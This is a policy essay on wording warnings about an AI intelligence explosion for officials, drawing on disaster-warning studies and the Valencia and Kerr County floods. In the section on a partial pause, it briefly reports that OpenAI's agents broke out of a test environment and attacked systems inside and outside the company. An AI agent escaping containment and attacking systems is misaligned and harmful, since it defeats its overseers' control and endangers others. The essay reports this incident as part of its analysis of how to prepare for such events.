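Longer warnings helped most when people knew little about the hazard. In further experiments with 767 people, 28% of those who read a 90-character radiation warning scored high on understanding, belief and readiness to decide, compared with 51% for a tsunami warning of the same length. With 1,380-character warnings, the figures were 62% for radiation and 74% for a tsunami, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance. Most officials know even less about an AI takeoff than the public knows about radiation, so a takeoff warning probably needs to be long.

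In focus groups, people who read the long message disliked getting instructions before they knew what had happened. A letter to an official should therefore describe the threat first.

### Whether a complete warning reduces checking

A message that answers people's questions should leave them with less to look up, but the evidence is mixed. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2018) found that longer messages made people less inclined to search for and confirm information. The same six researchers wrote the Homeland Security report and again used a radiation emergency, so this is not independent confirmation.

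Sutton, Vos and colleagues (2018, *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages*) did not find the effect. They asked 401 people, nearly all Californians, to imagine getting a tsunami warning on their phone while on holiday at the coast. Each person read one of four texts: a real National Weather Service warning from 2011, a clearer and more specific rewrite, a single 140-character version, or the rewrite split into eleven short messages.

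Understanding averaged 4.95 on a six-point scale for the rewrite and 4.27 for the short version. People who read the rewrite also found it easier to decide what to do (5.06 against 4.41). But which version people read made no significant difference to whether they would act before confirming the warning elsewhere. The eleven-part version did about as well as the full rewrite, which suggests that a sender can split a warning without making it much less effective.

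Newer work repeats this pattern. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared typical alerts with alerts built from the Warning Lexicon, a set of ready-made phrases covering 48 hazards and 112 protective actions (*The Warning Lexicon*, 2024). People who read the standardised alerts understood them better, believed them more and felt more able to protect themselves. According to Sutton's 2025 presentation, *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts*, the experiment had 973 participants in New York, and the standardised alerts did not change how much people wanted to search for information or whether they could decide what to do. A replication with 1,676 people in five other cities again favoured the standardised alerts.

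The New York alerts were all fairly short, while the Homeland Security experiment compared a 90-character text with one fifteen times as long. That may explain why only the Homeland Security team saw less searching. Sutton worked on all of these experiments, so replications by other teams would help. For now, a sender can expect a complete warning to improve understanding, but recipients may still check it.

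### From intentions to behaviour

Nearly all of these results describe what people say they would do after reading an imaginary alert. Kim, Martel and colleagues (2019), in *Wireless Emergency Alert messages*, observed what people did in simulations of a shooting and an explosion on a college campus. Only about one in five of those who received an alert took protective action immediately. In the tsunami experiment, by contrast, the average participant leaned towards acting before confirming, whichever text they read. The two settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but people probably act more slowly than they say they would.

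Bean and colleagues also surveyed 496 residents of Boulder, Colorado, who had received a phone alert about the flood of September 2013. Those who recalled getting more information about when the flood would come started avoiding flooded areas sooner. No other kind of information was clearly related to delay. People who received a link to further details also acted sooner, after an average of 112 minutes, compared with 298 for those who didn't. How frightened people felt was unrelated to how quickly they acted, so dramatic language may not make people act sooner. These are correlations from interviews held at least nine months after the flood, and more cautious people may simply have noticed more details.

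The survey also shows how differently people understand a simple instruction. Sirens along Boulder Creek broadcast the instruction to "proceed to higher ground". Respondents' estimates of how far above the creek that meant ranged from 0 to 500 feet, and 61% said 10 feet or less. "Slow down AI development" leaves at least as much room for interpretation. One company could take it to mean postponing a release by a month, and another could take it to mean halving the computing power it uses for research.

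Emergency managers in a focus group also intended to look for more information before taking shelter when given short warnings. This was a single group of volunteers, but there is little other evidence on how officials respond to the wording of a warning.

### "Possible" or "30% likely"

Older guidance tells officials to word a warning with certainty even when the outcome is uncertain. This suits an order to evacuate a valley that might flood, because people should leave whether the chance of a flood is 60% or 90%. It would be misleading in a takeoff warning, because the right action may depend on how likely takeoff is.

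Experiments with weather forecasts suggest that people can make good use of a probability. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked participants to play the manager of a road maintenance company and decide whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. Everyone saw a forecast of the overnight low. Some also saw the probability of freezing, advice on whether to salt, or both.

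People who saw the probability salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it was not, and they trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only the temperature grew reluctant to act, and seeing the probability reduced this reluctance. Advice alone did not improve decisions, but advice combined with a probability gave the best results.

A numerical probability helps people judge whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $5 million loss. If the loss has a 30% chance of happening, the precaution prevents $1.5 million in losses on average and is worth taking. At 10%, it prevents only $500,000 and is not. The word "possible" doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also wouldn't distinguish between the 20% and 8% chances that METR's experts and superforecasters, respectively, gave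 for a tripling in the speed of AI progress.

This may not fully carry over to AI, for two reasons. Weather forecasters can check thousands of past forecasts to see whether it froze on 30% of the nights when they said 30%, while nobody has a record of forecasting takeoffs. The participants could also practise over many decisions, while an official may face only one. So a developer that writes "30%" should also say whose judgement it is, how much its staff disagree, and what action it recommends.

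One experiment supports giving recipients a choice when the right action is unclear. *An Experimental Study of Message Strategies for Mobile Alerts and Warnings* (2023) tested messages about a safety risk on US residents. Wording that emphasised people's own choice made them more confident that they could make a good decision. The article recommends such wording, with links to more detail, when the place, timing and severity of a risk are ambiguous. A takeoff warning could set out two or three possible steps and what each would achieve.

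### An audit of two public warnings

Two of the most prominent warnings of 2026 came from the companies doing the research: Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, and *An Alien Mind*, a September essay by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Both were written for the general public and not as emergency alerts, and starting a debate is a reasonable aim for an essay. But both call on governments and companies to act, so it is fair to ask whether a recipient could act on them. The table's ratings are judgements, and it splits timing into its two parts.

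| Element | *When AI builds itself* | *An Alien Mind* |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Present: the company and two named authors | Present: a named chief scientist |
| Threat | Present: defines recursive self-improvement and gives measurements | Vague: names the same threat but cites only unspecified "internal results" |
| Consequences | Vague: loss of control, surveillance and manipulation, without likelihoods | Vague: cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and agents with their own objectives, without likelihoods |
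| Who is affected | Vague: mostly society as a whole | Vague: mostly humanity, though it singles out critical computer systems |
| When the threat arrives | Vague: "20XX?" | Vague: "the next few years" |
| When to act | Absent | Absent |
| What to do | Vague: build the means to verify a pause, then perhaps pause | Vague: voluntary slowdowns, mandatory safety standards and international coordination |

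Both texts are more specific about the source of the warning than about the deadline for acting on it. Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause needs to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions have been met, but it proposes none of the three. Pachocki writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", which is too vague for a minister to know whether to call a meeting this week or next year.

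The part of Pachocki's warning about computer security is the easiest to act on. He describes "a narrow window" in which to use the best available models to secure critical systems. An official responsible for the power grid would learn from this what the danger is, which systems it concerns and what to do about it, but not how long the window will stay open.

On the same day, OpenAI published its measurements of automated research and a target date, neither of which was in Pachocki's essay. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

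Loose wording also changes as people pass it on. Pachocki expects that the current speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". A LessWrong commentary, also called *An Alien Mind*, reports this as an expectation of recursive self-improvement in a few years, dropping the "could". Even a precise figure needs a definition beside it. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures running time, but Kahn describes it as more than three days of research output.

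### Why the dates are missing

The simplest explanation for the vague timing is that Anthropic does not know when a takeoff would come, or whether it will. It sets out three possible futures, including one in which progress stalls, though it considers that one unlikely. Replacing "20XX?" with "2028" would have made the warning more specific but less honest.

False precision also causes practical problems. OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target for building a system, not a forecast of a takeoff. An official who read it as a forecast might postpone all preparation until 2027. If March 2028 then passed without a takeoff, the official might wrongly treat the date as a failed prediction and dismiss the next warning.

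A sender who doesn't know when takeoff will happen can still include other dates in the warning. A developer knows when it took its last measurement, when it will take the next one and when it plans to start its next training run. It can also calculate when a trend would cross a given level if the trend continued, and say when it needs an answer. Similarly, the family by the river can agree to leave by four without knowing exactly when the water will reach the road.

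### The same warning in two versions

Both of these letters are invented, as are the company, the institute and all the figures. The vague one reads:

> **Invented example: Larkfield AI to the National AI Institute**
>
> We are seeing signs that AI is significantly accelerating our research. Although there is considerable uncertainty, much faster progress is possible in the near future, with major implications for society. We urge governments to treat this as a priority and would welcome a conversation about next steps.

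An official would have to write back to ask what had accelerated, by how much, and what Larkfield wanted. The specific version answers those questions:

In this invented example, the safety lead at Larkfield AI writes to the head of testing at the National AI Institute on Monday, October 11, 2027: "Our AI systems may be speeding up our own research. On a fixed set of 200 research tasks, our best model's score rose by 12 percentage points (plus or minus 3) from July to September, to 62%. It rose by 6 points from April to June. At 80%, we think AI could run most of our experiments without a researcher. We would reach 80% in mid-February 2028 at the latest rate (between mid-January and the end of March, given the margin of error), or at the end of June at the earlier rate. Our team puts the chance that the faster rate will last at 30%, with individual estimates from 15% to 50%. If the faster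 rate lasts, our staff may be unable to check the systems' work before we use it. Models that can break into the power grid's computers could also arrive before its operators are ready. An outside evaluator repeated 50 of the tasks and measured a rise of 10 points, but nobody outside Larkfield has checked whether the answers leaked into our training data. Please send two technical staff to repeat the full test by Friday, October 29. By Friday, November 12, please tell us whether you want us to delay the training run that starts on November 22. The data and my telephone number are attached."

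The official can check the arithmetic. The score has 18 points to go, which takes a quarter and a half at 12 points a quarter, two quarters at 9, and a little over one at 15. He also knows to check first for the possible leak, which the letter identifies as its weakest point. And he has a deadline, because the training run will start unless he asks for a delay by a given date.

Although the letter does not predict a takeoff, its exact figures could still mislead him. They all come from a single set of tasks, and Larkfield's view of what 80% would mean is a guess. A real company might also hesitate to send so much detail, because the figures would interest its competitors and the letter could later embarrass it.

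Nobody has tested letters like these on officials. A government institute could run a test cheaply by giving each version to half of a group of civil servants and recording what they ask, whom they call and what they decide. They would still be responding to an imaginary event, but they are the people who would receive the real letter.

The sender should also send the recipient another message if the danger passes. Sutton's presentation describes an experiment in which complete messages sent after an alert led people to search less for information and made it easier for them to decide what to do. If Larkfield's score rises by only 6 points from October to December, the safety lead should write again with the new figure and say which of her requests still stand.

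## Choosing a protective action that is ready to use

In the invented letter, Larkfield asks the National AI Institute whether to delay a training run that starts in six weeks. The official can give a useful answer only if he knows how much a delay would reduce the danger, what it would cost, and whether the institute has the right to ask for one. Households face similar questions when choosing how to protect themselves, and disaster researchers have studied which of those questions matter most.

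### How people compare protective actions

Lindell and Perry sort the qualities that people weigh in a protective action into two groups. Hazard-related attributes, such as effectiveness and other uses, describe what the action achieves, while resource-related attributes are what it requires, such as money, time, skill and cooperation. For example, a first-aid kit costs little and is useful after any accident, but bolting a house to its foundation helps mainly in an earthquake and takes tools and skill.

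According to the theory of reasoned action, from social psychology, people's opinion of an action is a better predictor of whether they will take it than their opinion of the hazard, which is a reason to study the two opinions separately. Someone can be terrified of earthquakes and still not bolt his house to its foundation because he doubts the bolts would hold. Similarly, an official might be convinced that a takeoff is dangerous and still do nothing because he thinks a pause would not work.

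In the household studies that Lindell and Perry review, hazard-related attributes predicted which precautions people took, while resource-related attributes had a small effect that was not statistically significant. *Citizens' Perceptions of Flood Hazard Adjustments*, a survey of 1,115 people in the Netherlands, found a similar pattern for flood preparations. People who thought a precaution was effective were more likely to intend to take it, but the survey did not find that people who thought it was costly were less likely to. Beliefs about what the precautions achieved also explained more of the differences in people's intentions than beliefs about the risk did.

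The results may be weak because most of these precautions are cheap, so cost can't explain much about which ones people take. The Dutch survey also measured intentions, and people can say they intend to buy sandbags without paying for them. The options for AI differ far more in what they require, from an extra monitoring tool to a treaty.

Lindell and Perry advise emergency managers to start by promoting the actions that give the most protection for the resources they use, and to promote more demanding actions once people have adopted those. That order suits earthquakes, because a town may have decades to prepare. With AI, a government that finished every easy step first might never start on the demanding ones, so it should begin preparing both at once.

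### What happens when no action is ready

People get their options for protective action from memory, from watching others, from reports of earlier disasters and from the warning itself. An official who receives a takeoff warning has little to draw on, because there has been no earlier takeoff, other governments are not visibly responding to one, and the public warnings of 2026 were vague about what to do.

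An official who receives a warning of AI takeoff will probably ask for more information. In the Protective Action Decision Model (PADM), people start searching when what they know is not enough to justify an action that takes a lot of resources. How much they need to know therefore depends on the action. Someone whose only option is to stop all AI research would want to be nearly certain first, while someone who could delay one training run by a month could act on much weaker evidence. An official with no option at all cannot answer "What could I do?", so he may go back to asking whether the threat is real, which he at least knows how to investigate.

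Nobody has tested this with officials, but the radiation experiment by Bean and colleagues offers some support. People whose message left out the instructions were more likely to plan to look for more information before acting.

Besides naming an action, a warning sometimes needs to specify what that action covers and what the alternatives are. According to Lindell and Perry, water contamination notices often tell people to boil their drinking water without explaining whether they also need boiled water for making ice, brushing their teeth or cooking pasta. The notices also frequently leave out alternatives such as bottled water. Similarly, a company ordered to "pause frontier training" would have to ask whether the order covers safety experiments, smaller models and tests of a model that has already finished training.

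### Seven options compared

Chan and colleagues suggest versions of most of the actions in the table. The ratings are judgements, since no one has surveyed officials or companies about them.

| Action | Protection against a takeoff | Value if no takeoff comes | Cost | Time to start | Skill needed | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More monitoring | Low alone, since it finds problems but slows nothing | High | Low | Days to weeks | Medium | One company |
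| Limits on internal use | Medium | Medium | Medium | Days | Medium | One company |
| Pausing particular workloads | Low to medium, since work can move elsewhere | Medium | Medium | Days | Medium | One company |
| Outside evaluation before internal use | Medium | High | Medium | Months to set up | High | Companies and evaluators |
| Emergency powers | Medium to high, within one country | Low | High | Days if the law exists, otherwise months or years | High | Lawmakers, agencies and courts |
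| Agreed slowdown between companies | High if every leading developer joins | Medium | High | Months | High | Rival companies |
| International agreement | Highest if countries can verify it | Medium | High | Probably years | Very high | Rival governments and their companies |

The actions that would do the most to slow a takeoff generally need the most cooperation and take the longest to arrange. An official who starts looking for options after the warning arrives will therefore find mostly weak ones available.

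A calculation with invented numbers shows why readiness matters. Suppose pausing one workload would remove 10% of the danger and has a 90% chance of being ready in time, while an international agreement would remove 75% but has a 4% chance of being ready in time. On average, the pause removes 9% of the danger and the agreement removes 3%, so the weaker action is the better choice. If several years of preparation raised the agreement's chance to 40%, it would remove 30% on average.

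To limit internal use, Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring companies to run certain automated research systems on isolated networks, so that an AI system could not escape or be stolen. They also suggest limiting how much a system's capabilities may increase within a given period. This would address the speed of a takeoff directly, but regulators would need a trustworthy measure of capability, and existing benchmarks are becoming too easy.

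Chan and colleagues propose that accredited private auditors or government bodies could test a system before a company starts using it for its own research. Evaluators could also work permanently inside certain companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. On-site evaluators would avoid much of the delay in METR's reviews of Anthropic.

Emergency powers would let officials order a company to stop. Chan and colleagues want governments to work out procedures with companies and data centre operators beforehand, including ways to pause specific research workloads. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows what can happen when a company restricts only part of its work.

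### A partial pause at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked computer systems inside and outside the company. OpenAI described its response in September.

On July 20 the company shut down its container service, which supplied the closed-off software environments it used for training. It then restored the service with significant additional restrictions. The amount of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows to fit the new rules.

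OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, had people attack them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Some workloads resumed under stronger controls and others stayed paused. Research continued even on the Astra class, which includes GPT-6 Astra. From July 20 to August 6, most of the computing power in its reinforcement learning experiments went to testing the safety and security improvements.

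On August 7, early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's risk framework. In response, the company added another restriction, requiring staff to run Astra in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%. The allocation to other classes rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

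OpenAI published only percentages, but they imply how much computing power Astra-class models had relative to other classes. If Astra-class models had 100 units before the restriction, they lost 59.2. Other classes gained 85% of that, or about 50 units. This was a 17.2% increase, so they must have started with about 293 units.

| Models | Before August 7 | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
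| Astra class | 100 | 41 | −59 |
| Other classes | about 293 | about 343 | about +50 |
| Total | about 393 | about 384 | about −9 |

The total therefore fell by only about 2%, although the restricted class lost more than half its computing power.

This was not necessarily a failure, because OpenAI wanted to keep a possibly dangerous model in secure environments, and using the spare computing power elsewhere did not interfere with that. But if the aim had been to slow AI research as a whole, restricting one class would have removed very little of the computing power behind it, because chips are too expensive to leave idle and researchers with a blocked experiment usually have another one waiting.

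The figures cover one week, one company and one kind of training. Other classes might have grown anyway, since teams were still restarting work after July. OpenAI calls the pattern "consistent with substitution" and says researchers reported finding other uses for the computing power, but there was no comparison group. Computing power is also only an input to progress. An hour of it spent on an older model might contribute much less to the next breakthrough than an hour on Astra, in which case the restriction slowed progress by more than 2%. The figures don't show whether this happened or whether competitors gained ground.

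The July measures had a larger effect on the total because they affected a service that much of the training depended on. An official who wants less research overall should probably limit the total computing power a company may use for research. A restriction that names one model may protect people only from that model.

### Deciding where the computing power goes

OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover how best to use computing power that new controls free up. In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, built 23 proposals around a similar idea. IFP starts from the request in *Pacing the Frontier* for ways to "deliberately pace" automated research, and criticizes the term as vague enough to cover many different policies.

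IFP would define pacing as a conditional plan. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move people and computing power to other work, such as spreading existing AI to more users, building new applications, or researching how to make further automation safer. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP mainly wants to prevent sudden jumps in dangerous abilities from arriving every week or every day, like the jump in cybersecurity that came with Anthropic's Mythos.

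At OpenAI, some of the freed computing power went to training and experiments on other models. Under IFP's plan, that would count as success only if the new work was safer or more useful to the public. A regulator would have to check what the other models were for, which is much harder than checking that a company has switched something off.

IFP says near-term policies should target only serious and irreversible harms and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. They should also be worthwhile even if the risks of automated research turn out to be small. Disaster researchers call this last quality usefulness for other purposes, and it predicted adoption in the household studies. IFP's proposals on resilience meet this requirement best. For example, IFP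 wants to give people who defend critical infrastructure free computing power and AI tools to find and fix software flaws, and to spend $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens early. Both would be useful without a takeoff, and IFP argues that stronger defences would also raise the level of danger at which pacing becomes necessary.

IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, to write the conditional plan in advance as a set of guidelines. These would set risk thresholds, the response to each, and a way of moving researchers and computing power without ruining the companies. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, and had earlier recommended a staff of 184.

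IFP expects most of the plan's benefit to come from government and industry thinking through the day after an explosion in capabilities. It does not argue that AI research is already dangerous enough to use the plan, and it does not ask the government or companies to commit to it. This makes the guidelines easier to agree on but leaves the hardest choices for later. IFP doesn't propose the thresholds, and companies could still argue during an emergency about whether to follow nonbinding guidelines.

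### Agreements between rivals

In September 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored the frontier AI safety laws of New York, Illinois and California called on all leading developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for governments (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They want the companies to negotiate the framework and let third parties verify that everyone keeps to it. They expect AI to advance faster than governments can respond, but they do not see the framework as a replacement for government action.

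*Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, proposes an agreement that has the right parties and includes verification. But the companies would have to write almost everything else, because the proposal has no threshold for slowing down, no procedure and no named verifier. The agreement would last until safety research catches up, but that condition for speeding up again is hard to use because there is no common unit for safety research and AI capabilities. Two companies could look at the same results and disagree about whether safety research had caught up.

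Companies would also risk lawsuits by negotiating, since subscribers sued four of them later that month over an alleged agreement to slow down. And they have reasons to distrust one another's promises. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Bores said that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

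Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. IFP expects that a reliable international agreement today would require intrusive measures such as mass inspections or shutting down data centres. Engineers are working on less intrusive methods. Inspectors could use a data centre's metered power use to infer what kind of work it is doing, and secure features built into chips could help confirm how the chips are used. An inspector could rerun a small sample of the calculations to see whether the results match. A trusted AI system could examine secret files, report only whether anyone broke the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

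None of these methods is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Meters can't monitor a data centre that nobody knows about, so intelligence agencies would also have to search for hidden ones. IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, and eventually a data centre whose work outsiders can fully verify. If officials want the option of an international agreement in a few years, they need to fund this work well before they decide whether to use it.

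### Objections to slowing down

Slowing AI research could delay its benefits. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion might bring new medical treatments and other technologies forward by years or decades. IFP's plan would reduce this loss because companies could put more effort into using the AI they already have, but a treatment that depends on a more capable model would still arrive later. The loss would be small for a two-week pause and could be very large for a ten-year one, so an official should ask how long a measure will last before accepting or rejecting this objection.

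A protective action could also give one company an advantage. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Even fair rules could protect whichever company is ahead when the rules take effect. A purely voluntary pause penalises the most cautious company. Setting the same published threshold for every developer would deal with the most blatant favouritism, though the threshold could still suit one company better than another.

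A government could also abuse its power to stop research by using it to punish a critic or take control of a valuable technology. But a takeoff could concentrate power too. Chan and colleagues fear that a state or company with far better AI than everyone else could overwhelm the institutions that normally restrain it. People who worry about abuse of power therefore have reason to fear both an emergency law and the lack of one. Their choice depends on which they think courts and legislatures could restrain more easily, an official with emergency powers or a company with far better AI.

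The most influential objection in Washington may be competition with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Axios, said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". This is a reason against a long pause in one country, but a much weaker reason against monitoring or outside evaluation, which need not slow anyone much. IFP estimates from past trends that Chinese models and open-weight models (those anyone can download) are about eight months behind the leading ones. If so, a two-week pause would use up a small part of the lead, and a year-long pause would use up all of it.

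Seven of IFP's proposals aim to lengthen that lead, for example by tightening controls on chips and the equipment for making them. IFP also wants the United States to develop joint guidelines with China. These aims may conflict, since tighter controls could make China less willing to let American inspectors into its data centres.

Refusing to prepare is also risky. IFP worries that if serious harm occurs before there is a plan, the public will demand action and politicians will respond with a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

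### What has to be ready beforehand

Lindell and Perry note that money and staff are easier to get once a crisis begins, but that time is then so short that improvised public communication can fail spectacularly. An improvised pause could easily fail too. Before a warning arrives, developers and officials need a named decision-maker, legal authority, a tested procedure and a condition for lifting the pause.

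Larkfield's letter goes to a head of testing, who may have no power to request a delay. He and the company's safety lead should both know who can approve one and which deputy can act when that person is away. IFP suggests something similar for the US government, with the Department of Commerce in charge of frontier AI and CAISI reporting directly to a senior White House or cabinet-level official.

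A company can usually pause its own training without permission, but officials need a law or a contract to make it pause. Since a law can take years, the institute could meanwhile sign an agreement under which Larkfield will delay any training run for up to 30 days on written request. Larkfield might accept because a short, predictable delay is better than an improvised order of unknown length. The agreement should also specify what Larkfield may do with the computing power during the delay, or the delay could turn out like OpenAI's August restriction.

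The condition for lifting a protective action should be measurable. OpenAI's account lists what staff did during the two-week pause, but no test that the company had to pass before resuming training. Larkfield mainly worries that its staff will be unable to check the AI systems' work, so the agreement could end the delay once reviewers find at least 95 of 100 faults that an evaluator has hidden in AI-written code. The delay should also expire after a fixed period unless the institute renews it in writing and gives reasons, which would make the power to delay harder to abuse. The figures here are invented, and the real ones would need testing.

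There is little published evidence from rehearsals. Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion and cite three existing exercises: a tabletop exercise by the AI Futures Project, a RAND exercise about a surprise in cyberspace, and Intelligence Rising. They report no findings from any of them, and so no evidence that practice helps officials choose faster or better. IFP proposes a contest to rehearse verification. Teams would run small computing clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated.

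A developer and a government institute could run a simpler exercise in a day. The developer would send a letter like Larkfield's without notice, clearly marked as a drill. Observers would record how long the letter took to reach someone with authority, which questions that person asked first, and whether the developer's engineers could stop a small training run and restart it without losing data. They should also note what the engineers did with the idle chips.

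## Why officials delay, and what delay costs

A drill like that would show where the time goes between a warning and an action. After real disasters, investigators look for this in logs and testimony. Jorge Suárez, the deputy head of emergencies in Spain's Valencia region, learned his trade fighting forest fires. In March 2026 he told an inquiry in the lower house of Spain's parliament that six minutes can be too long for one decision and two hours acceptable for another, depending on how fast the emergency is moving (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026).

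### Six parts of a delay

Lindell and his colleagues divide evacuation time into four stages: officials decide to warn, the warning reaches households, households prepare, and they travel. *Community Response to Hurricane Threat* (Lehman, Lindell and colleagues, 2020) examines when officials issue hurricane warnings, and a companion paper (Lindell, Lehman and colleagues, 2021) examines how long the warnings take to spread.

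Officials often need much of the available time to decide whether to warn. Sorensen and Mileti (1988), in *Warning and evacuation*, concluded that emergency organisations can usually issue a warning in about three to four hours. They can act faster, but with less than an hour of lead time some people never hear the warning. These figures predate mobile phone alerts, which have sped up the spread of warnings much more than the decision to issue them.

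For AI it helps to split the officials' part further, because different people control each piece of it.

| Component | It ends when |
|---|---|
| Detection | Someone has a measurement that shows the threat |
| Reporting | The measurement reaches a person who can order protective action |
| Confirmation | That person has checked it well enough to decide |
| Decision | Someone with authority chooses an action |
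| Transmission | The people who must act receive the order or warning |
| Implementation | They finish the action |

The total delay is the sum of the six if each starts when the previous one ends. It is shorter if they overlap, for instance if engineers prepare to pause a training run while an official is checking the evidence.

### Valencia, October 29, 2024

The floods in Valencia killed about 230 people. Most of the deaths followed the overflow of the Poyo ravine, which runs through towns south of the city. National agencies forecast the weather and measured the rivers, while the regional government decided whether to send an alert to people's phones.

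The river and weather times below come from a chronology by Spain's environment ministry, MITECO (2024). The ministry oversees both national agencies, so its chronology gives one side's account. The other times come from Suárez's testimony and from court evidence reported in *Salomé Pradas and the Fire Chief stopped the ES-Alert dispatch*, an article in the Catalan newspaper ARA.

| Time | Event |
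|---|---|
| 07:36 | The weather agency issues a red warning, its highest level |
| 12:07 | The river authority emails that the Poyo is carrying 264 cubic metres of water a second and rising |
| 16:13 | It emails that the flow has fallen to 28.7 |
| About 17:15 | Suárez suggests a mass phone message for Utiel, an inland town where people are stranded on roofs |
| 17:38 | He suggests one again, for towns below the Forata dam, which might fail |
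| 18:00 | The regional minister in charge, Salomé Pradas, suspends the emergency committee's online meeting and continues with the people in the room |
| 18:38 | Staff email a finished text to the team that would send the alert |
| 18:43 | The river authority emails that the Poyo has reached 1,686 and is rising |
| After 19:00 | The committee learns about the Poyo from pictures and mayors' phone calls |
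| 20:11 | The first alert tells people to avoid travelling |
| 20:57 | A second alert tells them to stay at home and get to a higher place |

Making the decision took most of the time. The first alert went out two hours and 33 minutes after Suárez's suggestion about the dam. In his account, the argument was about the message, and nobody seems to have doubted for long that the dam was in danger.

His first draft told people to go to high ground immediately. The head of the fire service, José Miguel Basset, feared this would cause a stampede and wanted communications experts to review the draft. The version staff finished at 18:38 told people only to stay at home. Suárez believes someone removed the line about high ground because it was the most alarming part.

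The finished text then went unsent for another 93 minutes. Senior officials wanted to tell the mayors first and called a video conference, which no mayor managed to join. Technicians could not send anything without Pradas's permission, according to testimony in ARA's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*. Pradas was trying to reach the regional president, Carlos Mazón. A call log she gave the court, described in ARA's *The DANA judge*, shows that she could not get through to him between 18:30 and 19:43.

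The reporting failure was shorter but may have mattered more. The river authority took three minutes to email its 18:40 reading, but it had sent no flow reading for the Poyo since 16:13, when the water was falling. The flow had risen almost sixtyfold in between. Rainfall alerts kept arriving, and anyone could have checked the river gauge online, but the last message about the flow had been reassuring.

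Staff in the emergency centre did not tell the committee about the new reading when it came. ARA's *This was the minute-by-minute report of the DANA day* (2025) gives several reasons. The centre had less than half its planned staff and had taken 2,438 emergency calls between 17:00 and 18:00. Staff did not think they had permission to interrupt the committee, and they were relying on five people from the river authority, who were taking part online, to pass on the news. But Pradas had suspended the online meeting at 18:00, and it did not resume until about 19:00, so those five people were cut off when the reading arrived.

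The failure may have begun earlier. A fire officer testified that the emergency centre already knew at 17:30 that the ravine was in a critical state, according to ARA's *A fire chief confirms that the Generalitat (Catalan government) was already aware*. If so, the news took at least an hour and a half to reach others in the same building.

A faster decision alone would not have been enough. If Pradas had approved Suárez's draft at 17:45, the alert would have gone to the towns below the dam. The dam did not fail, and most of the people who died were near the Poyo. But if staff had passed on the 18:43 email at once, the committee could have widened the area of the already drafted alert. It might then have gone out by 19:00, more than an hour before it did, though the ravine had been overflowing since about 18:00.

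The official inquiries agree on much of the timing but not on the blame. La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025) reports that the investigating judge called the alert markedly late and wrong in its content, and said that the deaths could have been avoided, though the damage could not. ARA's *The DANA judge amends a Civil Guard report* (2025) reports that she also rejected the theory that national agencies had kept information from the region, and wrote that the only information blackout was the period when the committee worked without its online members.

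The regional parliament reached a different conclusion. Its report, passed by two parties including Mazón's own, cleared the regional government and blamed Madrid (Qué!, *PP y Vox aprueban en las Cortes Valencianas un dictamen*, 2026). *Meses de trabajo sobre la DANA en el Congreso y el Senado* (Pellicer Terol, 2026) reports that the inquiries in both houses of the national parliament ended in October 2026 without conclusions because the parliamentary term ran out. Officials who delay a warning, and everyone who was waiting for them to act, can therefore expect years of argument about who was responsible.

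### Kerr County, July 4, 2025

In Kerr County, Texas, the delay came at a different point. The Guadalupe River flooded before dawn on a holiday and killed more than a hundred people in the county, including 25 campers and two counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp.

The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning for the county at 1:14 a.m. and raised it to a flash flood emergency, its most serious level, at 4:03. At a legislative hearing in Kerrville on July 31, 2025, local officials said that the sheriff woke at about 4:20 and that the county's emergency coordinator was ill in bed when someone woke him at about 5:30.

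At 4:22 a.m., according to recordings of emergency radio traffic, a volunteer firefighter asked for a message telling residents to find higher ground. The dispatcher said a supervisor would have to approve it. The county's first messages went out more than an hour later, and some residents didn't get theirs until after 10 a.m.

| Component | Valencia | Kerr County |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Minutes for the 18:40 reading, after a gap of two and a half hours | At least three hours before the worst of the flood |
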